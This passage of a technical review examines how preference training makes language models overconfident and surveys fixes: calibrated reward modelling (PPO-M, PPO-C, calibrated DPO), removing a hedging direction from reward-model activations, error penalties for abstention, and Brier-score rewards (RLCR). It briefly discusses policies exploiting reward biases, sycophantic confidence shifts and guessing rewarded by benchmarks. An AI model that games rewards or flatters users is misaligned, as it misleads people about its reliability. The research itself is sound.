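This is the best evidence that a reward model's bias can pass to the policy. Llama3-8B did not become more confident when the researchers used the same kind of prompts with a corrected reward model, so asking for confidence during training did not cause the increase by itself. The result may also explain why Lamparth and colleagues saw no rise in stated confidence from training on a biased reward model alone, since the bias can only affect the scores of text that the policy writes during training.

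Damage to a model's token probabilities doesn't necessarily extend to the probabilities it states in its answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. Someone who has access only to a post-trained model may therefore get a better estimate by asking for its confidence than by reading its token probabilities.

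More recent models can still be extremely overconfident on hard questions. *BAS* (2026) tested five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. Their ECE was typically between 60% and 90%. An overconfident model with an ECE of 60% can get at most 40% of its answers right, and one with an ECE of 90% at most 10%, so these figures partly reflect the choice of questions.

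The researchers then fitted a curve that converts each model's confidence to the accuracy observed on a separate set of questions. This reduced ECE to a few percent. But the curve never goes down as confidence goes up, so it can't rank a doubtful answer above a confident one. The adjusted confidence matches accuracy more closely on average, but it is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The test covered models from 2024 and 2025 but not their base versions, so it can't show how much of their overconfidence came from preference training.

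### Reward bias and other causes

Leng and colleagues' experiment with confidence requests links the bias in a reward model to the confidence scores a policy states. Token probabilities can become overconfident without a bias about tone. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred answers were the correct labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or empty strings. Neither side had a more confident tone, so the pairs could not teach the model to avoid hedging. The overconfidence must have come from how DPO sharpens the probabilities.

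Training with right-or-wrong rewards can also change which confidence signals are useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems with different methods, none of which used human preferences. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few next tokens. They first measured it before the model began to reason, and checked whether it was higher for problems the model went on to solve.

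The starting model had an average AUC of 0.594 on this test. After reinforcement learning, its AUC was 0.320, well below chance, so the model was usually more confident about problems it would fail than about those it would solve. One possible reason is that training makes the opening of a solution nearly automatic, whatever the problem.

Confidence over the finished solution changed in the opposite way. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence and took a majority vote among them. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the copy trained with SFT. Measuring confidence at only one point could therefore suggest either that reinforcement learning had harmed it or that it had improved it.

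SFT may contribute as well, but the evidence conflicts. In the Tülu 3 series, SFT made confident errors about four times as common before any preference training. But the SFT version of Mistral-7B that Nakkiran and colleagues tested stayed fairly well calibrated, as did the SFT model in *Know When You're Wrong*. The studies measure different things, and a model can make more confident errors and still be calibrated if it also gives more confident right answers. In Tülu 3, though, the share of confident answers that were wrong doubled after SFT, which greater knowledge alone wouldn't explain.

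*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists further causes of overconfidence. One is sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. Another is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. A third is the chat format. The paper cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it.

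The prompt format can have a large effect. Huang and colleagues compared base models with post-trained models. They tested the post-trained models first in the usual chat format and then with a bare prompt of "Q:", the question and "A:".

| Model | Confident errors: base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
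| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the models' weights, the parameters that training adjusts, account for most of the increase, but their results show only that these changes contribute to it. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the extra confident errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. Without that format, the post-trained models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

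The comparison is slightly uneven because the base models also saw an instruction and two worked examples that the bare prompt left out. Giving every model the same examples, with and without the chat format, would show more clearly how much each contributes. That still wouldn't separate the effects of preference training and SFT, since the post-trained models went through more than one stage of training.

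## Can a reward model be corrected so that it stops penalizing honest doubt?

Researchers can remove most of a reward model's penalty for a particular expression of doubt, but there is little evidence so far that policies trained on the corrected scores express doubt when doubt is warranted. Leng and colleagues trained policies with two kinds of correction. Both lowered the policies' stated confidence, but that confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right. Fein and colleagues brought the penalty for one hedge close to zero in five reward models, but they didn't train a policy on the corrected scores.

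### Teaching the reward model with confidence numbers

PPO-M, short for "PPO with calibrated reward modeling", corrects the reward model before policy training begins. Leng and colleagues took a finished reward model and trained it further on pairs from 12 public preference datasets, about 2,500 pairs from each. As in their tests of bias, they added a request for a confidence rating and made two versions of every answer, one with a random high number and one with a random low number. The loss is

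loss = −log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) )

Training on this loss leads the reward model to score the chosen answer higher when its number is high, and the rejected answer higher when its number is low. Each term compares two versions of the same answer, so the loss doesn't train the model to tell which of two different answers is better. The model has to keep that ability from its earlier training, and it seems to. On RewardBench answers without numbers, the corrected Llama model distinguished chosen from rejected answers about as well as before.

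The effect of doubt on the score should depend on whether the answer is right, and PPO-M at least makes it depend on the answer. Let q be the chance, judging from an answer's text, that it was the chosen one in its pair, and let d be the lead that a high number gives it over a low one. The average loss for that answer is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

which is lowest when d = log( q/(1 − q) ). An answer with a 90% chance of being the chosen one should gain 2.2 points from a high number, one with a 60% chance should gain 0.41, and one with a 40% chance should lose 0.41. A high number therefore earns more whenever q is above one half.

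The policy's best choice is then to state high confidence for any answer that is more likely than not to be preferred. Suppose the starting model writes high and low confidence numbers equally often after an answer with a 60% chance of being preferred. With β at 0.1, the 0.41-point lead would make a fully trained policy write a high number 98% of the time. A reader could tell that the answer is probably good, but not that its chance is only 60%.

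The loss also treats every number from 7 to 10 the same, and numbers from 4 to 6 never appear in the training data. Earlier training therefore largely determines which high number the policy writes. On TruthfulQA, the policy trained with ordinary PPO tended to write 10, and the one trained with PPO-M tended to write 9.

Another problem is that q measures preference, not correctness. The 12 datasets include helpfulness, coding, math and safety data. The rejected answer in a safety dataset can be accurate but harmful, and PPO-M would train the reward model to favor low confidence for it. Leng and colleagues noticed a similar problem in math data, where both answers often reach the same solution in different ways. Where a dataset had quality ratings, they kept only pairs whose ratings were far apart. This removes many pairs of equally correct answers, but two wrong answers can also differ widely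 in quality. PPO-M would then train the reward model to favor high confidence for the better one, even though it is wrong.

### Adjusting the score during policy training

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training program uses its scores. When the policy answers a prompt that asks for a confidence rating, the program removes the rating, has the reward model score the remaining text, and then calculates

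reward = r + w (r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the rating, s is the stated confidence rescaled from 0 to 1, and w sets the size of the adjustment. The average is a running average of earlier scores, with each new batch weighted at 10%. If the policy gives no rating, s is 0.5 and the reward is just r.

With w at 2, the value in the main experiments, and an average of 1.0, the formula gives these rewards:

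| Score without the rating | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The reward model doesn't receive the confidence rating as input, so its bias toward high numbers can't affect the result. The policy gets more reward for high confidence when its answer scores above average, and for low confidence when its answer scores below average.

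The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, however, so the best value of s is always at one end of the scale. If an answer's expected score is 1.5, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives a reward of 1.7, and stating 1 gives 2.0. If the expected score is 0.5, the best confidence to state is 0. No expected score makes 0.7 the best choice, whereas a proper scoring rule would make 0.7 best for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The drift penalty can still keep a real policy away from the ends of the scale.

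Setting w to 2 has another consequence. The formula can then be rewritten as

reward = average + 2s (r − average)

At zero confidence, every answer receives exactly the average reward. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 0.5 and one that scores −3 both receive 1.0, so a policy that reports zero confidence has no incentive to improve its answer. With any larger w, a worse answer would receive more than a better one at zero confidence. This may help explain a trade-off that Leng and colleagues found when they varied w. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 cut the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but lowered the Llama policy's scores on two tests of general ability, from 8.03 to 7.87 on MT-Bench and from 14.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard.

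Comparing each score with an average over all prompts is also questionable. Bradley–Terry training compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every answer's score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference comparisons therefore don't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another. If a reward model gives recipes an average score of 3 and math proofs an average of −1, PPO-C would reward high confidence on nearly all recipes and low confidence on nearly all proofs, regardless of quality.

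The choice of average affects the results. When Leng and colleagues kept the average fixed at its starting value, the ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225, about the same as with an uncorrected reward model and the same prompts. This is probably because the policy's scores rise during training, so most answers soon score above a fixed average and are rewarded for confidence.

### What the corrected policies learned

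The table gives averages over six datasets for Llama3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. The row for uncorrected PPO with confidence requests is the fairest baseline for both methods, because all three policies were given prompts that asked for a rating. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions and Arena-Hard has 500 technical ones.

| Training | ECE | AUC | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
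|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.426 | 0.551 | 51.5% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 54.1% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Uncorrected PPO with confidence requests | 0.459 | 0.506 | 53.8% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 54.4% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 53.6% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

Both corrections prevented the damage that requests for confidence caused when the reward was uncorrected. They also lowered ECE on all six datasets compared with ordinary PPO, with little change in accuracy or general ability.

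For these direct answers, the two methods did not consistently raise AUC, although the paper says they did. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M raised AUC on three datasets and lowered it on three, while PPO-C raised it on four and lowered it on two. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C's AUC was 0.486, slightly worse than guessing which answers were right. In Mistral-7B's direct answers to the math, science and commonsense questions, PPO-M lowered both ECE and AUC, so stated confidence moved closer to accuracy on average but became less useful for finding errors.

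An overconfident model can improve its ECE by lowering every confidence score by the same amount. If a model as accurate as the PPO-M policy wrote "Confidence: 9" after every answer, its average ECE would be 0.356, slightly better than PPO-M's. If a model as accurate as the PPO-C policy always wrote "Confidence: 8", its ECE would be 0.30, also better than the real policy's. Both models would have an AUC of 0.5. The lower ECE in the table therefore isn't evidence that the policies learned to report less confidence in answers that are more likely to be wrong.

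Combining the two methods didn't help. The policy's average ECE was 0.436, higher than with ordinary PPO. Adding the usual preference loss to PPO-M's loss raised the average to 0.453. (For the version without that loss, the paper's comparison table repeats figures reported elsewhere for a variant of PPO-C, apparently by mistake, but the combined loss also does worse than the PPO-M policy in the main results.)

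These experiments test the numerical confidence scores that the policy states on request, and a correction for scores may not carry over to wording. PPO-C removes "Confidence: 3" before scoring but leaves "I'm not sure, but I think" in the text, so any penalty for that phrase remains. PPO-M never trains on pairs that differ in such a phrase.

### The version for DPO

Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M to DPO. Calibrated DPO keeps the usual comparison between the chosen and rejected answers and adds the two confidence comparisons from PPO-M:

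loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) + w × (PPO-M loss)

Here r is the log-ratio score from ordinary DPO. The researchers started from models that others had already trained with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models further with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without confidence numbers. The table again shows averages across six datasets with direct answers.

| Model | Training | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
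|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original DPO | 0.395 | 0.553 | 55.7% |
| Mistral-7B | More ordinary DPO | 0.325 | 0.541 | 56.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Calibrated DPO | 0.264 | 0.609 | 56.4% |
| Llama3-8B | Original DPO | 0.498 | 0.532 | 48.7% |
| Llama3-8B | More ordinary DPO | 0.488 | 0.538 | 49.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Calibrated DPO | 0.329 | 0.579 | 49.6% |

The paper's strongest results are for calibrated DPO, which raised AUC on all six datasets for both models, so their stated confidence became more informative as well as lower. For Mistral-7B, ordinary DPO on the extra pairs produced more than half of the drop in ECE but didn't improve AUC.

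Calibrated DPO may work better because it trains directly on low confidence scores, supplying both a high and a low score after every answer and adjusting their probabilities. In PPO, the reward can reinforce a low score only if the policy generates one, which these policies rarely did. Calibrated DPO's AUC of about 0.6 is still not far above chance (0.5).

Leng and colleagues list some loss of performance as a limitation of this version, but Mistral-7B's scores for general ability rose from 7.83 to 7.85 on MT-Bench and from 13.4 to 15.9 on Arena-Hard.

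### Removing the direction for doubt

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model's response to hedging without further training. A reward model turns each answer into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from the last list. If hedged answers differ consistently from plain ones, the difference should appear as a direction in the space of activations, and removing that direction should remove the model's reaction to hedging.

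To find the direction, the researchers ran the reward model on the same questions and answers with the hedged and plain openings from their bias tests. They used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and 1,172 from the fourth. With h for the activations at the last token, the direction is

p = (average h for hedged answers − average h for plain answers), scaled to length 1

For any new answer, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

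h′ = h − α (p·h) p

When α is 1, the subtraction removes the entire component along p. Suppose that p·h is 3 for a hedged answer and 1 for its plain version, and that the model deducts half a point for each unit along p. The hedge then lowers the score by 1 point. After the subtraction, both answers have 0 along p, so this penalty disappears.

In many reward models, the last step from activations to score is linear. Subtracting the full component along p then makes the average score gap between hedged and plain answers exactly zero on the examples that define p, because the average difference in activations points along p and is removed entirely. Individual pairs can still have positive or negative gaps, and whether the corrected model ranks answers properly depends on whether those gaps favor the correct answers.

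| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer (average of four benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 33.6 → 46.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5.3 → 59.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 12.5 → 64.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26.3 → 69.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 59.8% |

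The remaining gaps depend partly on correctness. After the correction, the hedged version of a wrong answer scored higher than the plain one more than half the time in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, up from one before the correction. When a reward model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it still preferred the plain version of the right answer in all 20 combinations, usually by 55% to 77%. When it had ranked them wrongly, it preferred the hedged version in 18 of 20. Before the correction, most of the models showed little of this dependence.

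This is much closer to the ideal ordering than what a reward model that ignores hedging would produce. But the researchers tested the correction with the same hedge they had used to find p, and p may reflect the hedge's extra length as well as its doubt. The earlier comparison on ordinary RewardBench 2 answers is some evidence that the correction also affects other wording, since the altered models tended to switch to answers that expressed more uncertainty.

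Fein and colleagues found a separate direction for each of the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", and removed all three. The table shows how this changed the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether it had picked the right answer.

| Reward model | Unaltered | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
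| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than 60% in both Llama-based models, which had started with the highest correlations. According to the researchers, those models' reactions to the labels already carried some information about correctness, which the removal destroyed along with the bias. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose α for each model, and a poor choice could leave the scores less informative than before.

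The hedging correction had almost no effect on general accuracy. In the main results, the five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after the correction, although the figures for individual models average 69.8% afterward. DeBERTa lost about 2 points, and no other model changed by more than 0.6 points.

However, accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, and a policy also responds to how much higher it scores. In one of the Skywork models, the hedging correction shrank the average lead of chosen over rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. If β stayed the same, this would weaken the whole training signal about as much as quadrupling the drift penalty. Lamparth and colleagues note more generally that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies. Someone using the corrected model would probably have to adjust β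 and then check whether the policy hedges more on the answers it gets wrong.

### Choosing corrections automatically

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that selects its own corrections for each new set of answers. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

BiasReducer changes the final weights of the reward model instead of the activations, but for a linear last step the two changes have the same form. If w is the list of weights that turns activations into a score, then

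w·( h − α (p·h) p ) = ( w − α (w·p) p )·h

so removing p from every answer's activations has the same effect as removing it once from the weights. The methods differ in how they find the direction and how far they go.

Liu and colleagues find directions by training a small network on the differences in activations between chosen and rejected answers in about 54,000 pairs. They assign one of the network's internal values to each feature and train it to track a measurement of that feature in the text. For most features they also use rewrites that add or remove the feature. Hedging has no such rewrites, so its direction depends only on hedges that happened to occur in the data. Answers with hedges may also be longer or less accurate than those without, and the direction may include these differences.

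For each feature, the method then picks the edit that changes scores most without lowering accuracy by more than 2 points on a separate set of preference pairs. It doesn't check whether the bias is gone, so an edit can go past the point where the score no longer varies with the feature, and the reward model may end up biased the other way.

Given a new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the features by two quantities, how strongly the scores vary with the feature and how much the edit would change them. It needs no labels for this. One version applies the top-ranked edit and another combines up to four. The combined version raised average accuracy over five reward models on three tests:

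- from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has a plainer style
- from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human choices in which people rejected the longer answer
- from 67.0% to 73.9% on seven parts of JudgeBiasBench, one of which tests assertiveness

On the last two tests, the misleading feature nearly always belongs to the worse answer, so a reward model can gain accuracy by penalizing it, as with the judges that Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy guards only against large mistakes of this kind. The gains also combine several features, so they don't show how much the edits for hedging or confidence contributed.

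Liu and colleagues went a step beyond the hedging experiments by Fein and colleagues by training policies on the edited scores. With a corrected 7-billion-parameter reward model, a Qwen policy's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. A Llama policy's answers also became shorter, with no real change in quality. The ratings covered quality, verbosity and sycophancy, so they don't measure whether either policy became better calibrated.

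### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias can also strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and each carries a little information about quality. If a correction stops the policy from raising its reward through one of these features, the policy may use another instead.

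A length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens made a small Llama policy more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

A length penalty meant only to shorten answers could also discourage expressions of doubt. The opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" has about nine tokens, so including it would lower the reward by 0.36 points under the smaller penalty. By a rough calculation, with β at 0.02 as in the experiment, that reduction alone would divide the odds of using the phrase by e¹⁸, or about 66 million, at the exact optimum. Real training stops well short of that optimum, and the experiment didn't count hedges.

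If the direction that Fein and colleagues remove contains some of the reward model's penalty for extra words, a policy trained on the corrected scores might write longer answers. It might also hedge unnecessarily.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by how they affect the true quality of the policy's answers and whether they change another irrelevant feature.

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
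|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

There is a proof that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can separate success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. This is because a correction is estimated on one set of answers, while training moves the policy toward different ones. A method can remove the link between score and length in the fixed set and leave the link between score and confidence unchanged. In the answers that the trained policy writes, length and confidence may be related differently, and both links can change.

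RewardBench 2 accuracy gives only limited evidence about a hedging correction. High accuracy after the correction shows that the reward model still ranks the benchmark's answers well, but a policy trained on its scores may write answers unlike any in the benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm that its correction had succeeded.

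They recommend testing each correction with at least two policies, either by training them or by using the reward model to pick the best of many sampled answers. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. A test for hedging would compare policies trained on the original and corrected scores, and count hedges separately in right and wrong answers. A useful correction would add hedges mainly to wrong answers, without lowering accuracy or making answers much longer.

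## Can training reward accurate confidence directly?

Training can reward accurate confidence directly if a program can check the answers. The best methods bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy on the kind of question it was trained on, with little loss of accuracy. Most of the evidence is about confidence numbers on factual and math questions, and much less is about hedges in ordinary prose.

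### Right-or-wrong grading

The simplest replacement for a reward model is a program that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in RLVR. Under this grading, a policy neither gains nor loses by hedging. If asked for the capital of Australia, it earns 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", with or without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front.

Right-or-wrong grading discourages abstention, because "I don't know" scores 0 while a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday scores higher on average by naming a date than by abstaining, even with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

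Many benchmarks create the same incentive, and developers use benchmarks to choose between models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts.

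*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on it than GPT-5-mini, but gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

### Error penalties and confidence thresholds

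The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L and "I don't know" earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty has to be

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%, but the 2026 version has the correct figure.) Thresholds of 50% and 90% require penalties of 1 and 9, and right-or-wrong grading has a threshold of zero because it doesn't penalize wrong answers.

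Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.75, and an error scores 0, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 75%.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since misstating an elevator's capacity does more harm than misstating an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include its scoring rule. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, without stating a confidence number.

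The researchers tried this on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this method reduced errors but lowered every model's score. When the researchers stated and applied the penalty rule, the method raised the score at every penalty they tried, from 0 to 9. The result at 0 isn't evidence about abstention, because there they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

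All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, though not often enough. Without the double check, they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model can abstain often without applying the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on short trivia questions, using 12 versions of four open models from three stages of post-training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

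When the prompt stated a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention with that line (−0.8 percentage points) and lowered it by 5.5 points without it.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the threshold changes its belief about the answer. Moon found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model.

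The models may apply the rule but misestimate their chances of being right. Moon tested this by giving them the chance that a proposed answer was right and having them choose whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Their average rose to 0.182 when the problem was purely abstract, with no question or answer attached. This suggests that the models may be able to partly follow the rule but fail to apply it to their own answers.

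Moon also fine-tuned one model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt. The training prompts used thresholds of 50% and 90%. Afterward, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training with four thresholds mostly corrected this, but the model then answered 93% of the questions when asked to keep its reply to a few words.

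A program outside the model can apply the threshold more consistently. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert that judgment to a probability, and let a program decide whether to show the answer. The program showed 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" prompt at 50%, but had little or no advantage at the higher thresholds. When Moon fitted the conversion on one trivia dataset and used it on another with more obscure questions, the program scored lower at 75% than it would have by abstaining on every question.

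These results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so larger or newer models may follow it better.

### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

Reinforcement learning can include the value of abstaining in the reward instead of the prompt. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward r for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering earns more than abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2.

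They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The threshold column follows from the formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
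| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

The questions have four possible answers, so even a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Abstaining therefore never beats guessing when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, and neither model abstained at that reward.

Qwen became more selective as the reward rose. At 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, compared with 67.5% before training, when it had to answer everything. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by 19.5 points, while the share it got wrong fell by 22.2.

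Granite stopped answering altogether when the reward for abstaining was 0.3, so it earned 0.3 points per question. If it had kept the answers it gave when the reward was 0 and abstained on the rest, it would have earned about 0.33. Complete abstention was therefore close to the best policy but probably not the best. It is also hard for training to reverse, because the algorithm learns from differences between several responses to the same question, and there are none if every response is "I don't know".

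On open-ended math problems, by contrast, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training and never after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, probably because it abstained too rarely for the reward to reinforce the behavior. Jha and colleagues then added a step before this training, fine-tuning Granite on medical exam data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, the model then abstained on 39% of the math problems, but it got only 35% right, compared with 66% without the fine-tuning.

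The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about 10 points may be due to chance. The extreme results, such as the rise in Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78%, are too large to be due to chance.

### Rewarding an accurate number

An abstention reward trains the model to use one confidence threshold for deciding whether to answer. If the model instead states an accurate confidence number, readers can choose their own threshold. A proper scoring rule gives the model an incentive to state its confidence accurately.

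Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine such a rule with right-or-wrong grading in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

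p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, stating 0.5 gives 0.45, and stating 1 gives 0.40. But PPO-C uses a reward that is linear in the stated confidence, which favors stating the lowest or highest confidence.

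When a model reports the confidence that maximizes its expected reward, the average reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, so more accurate answers still get a higher average reward. A model that gives Canberra a 70% chance of being right and Sydney 20% can expect a reward of 0.49 for answering "Canberra" with 70% confidence, but only 0.04 for answering "Sydney" with 20% confidence.

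The RLCR reward is also equivalent to testing the model at many thresholds. Suppose the model states its confidence q, an examiner then draws a threshold t at random, and the answer counts only if q is above t. As in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Suppose also that the examiner favors low thresholds, drawing t with density 2(1 − t). Then a right answer earns 2q − q² on average, which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q², the same as the two RLCR rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this equivalence in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

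### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They trained other copies on 15,000 math problems. The table compares RLCR with right-or-wrong training alone and with right-or-wrong training plus a second model that estimates the first one's chance of being right.

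| Model | Accuracy, ECE and AUC on the training task | Accuracy, ECE and AUC on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | |
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Same, with second model | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |
| **Math** | | |
| Before training | 56.1%, 0.39, 0.56 | 47.8%, 0.45, 0.53 |
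| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.47 | 52.5%, 0.49, 0.52 |
| Same, with second model | 72.9%, 0.10, 0.78 | 52.5%, 0.33, 0.55 |
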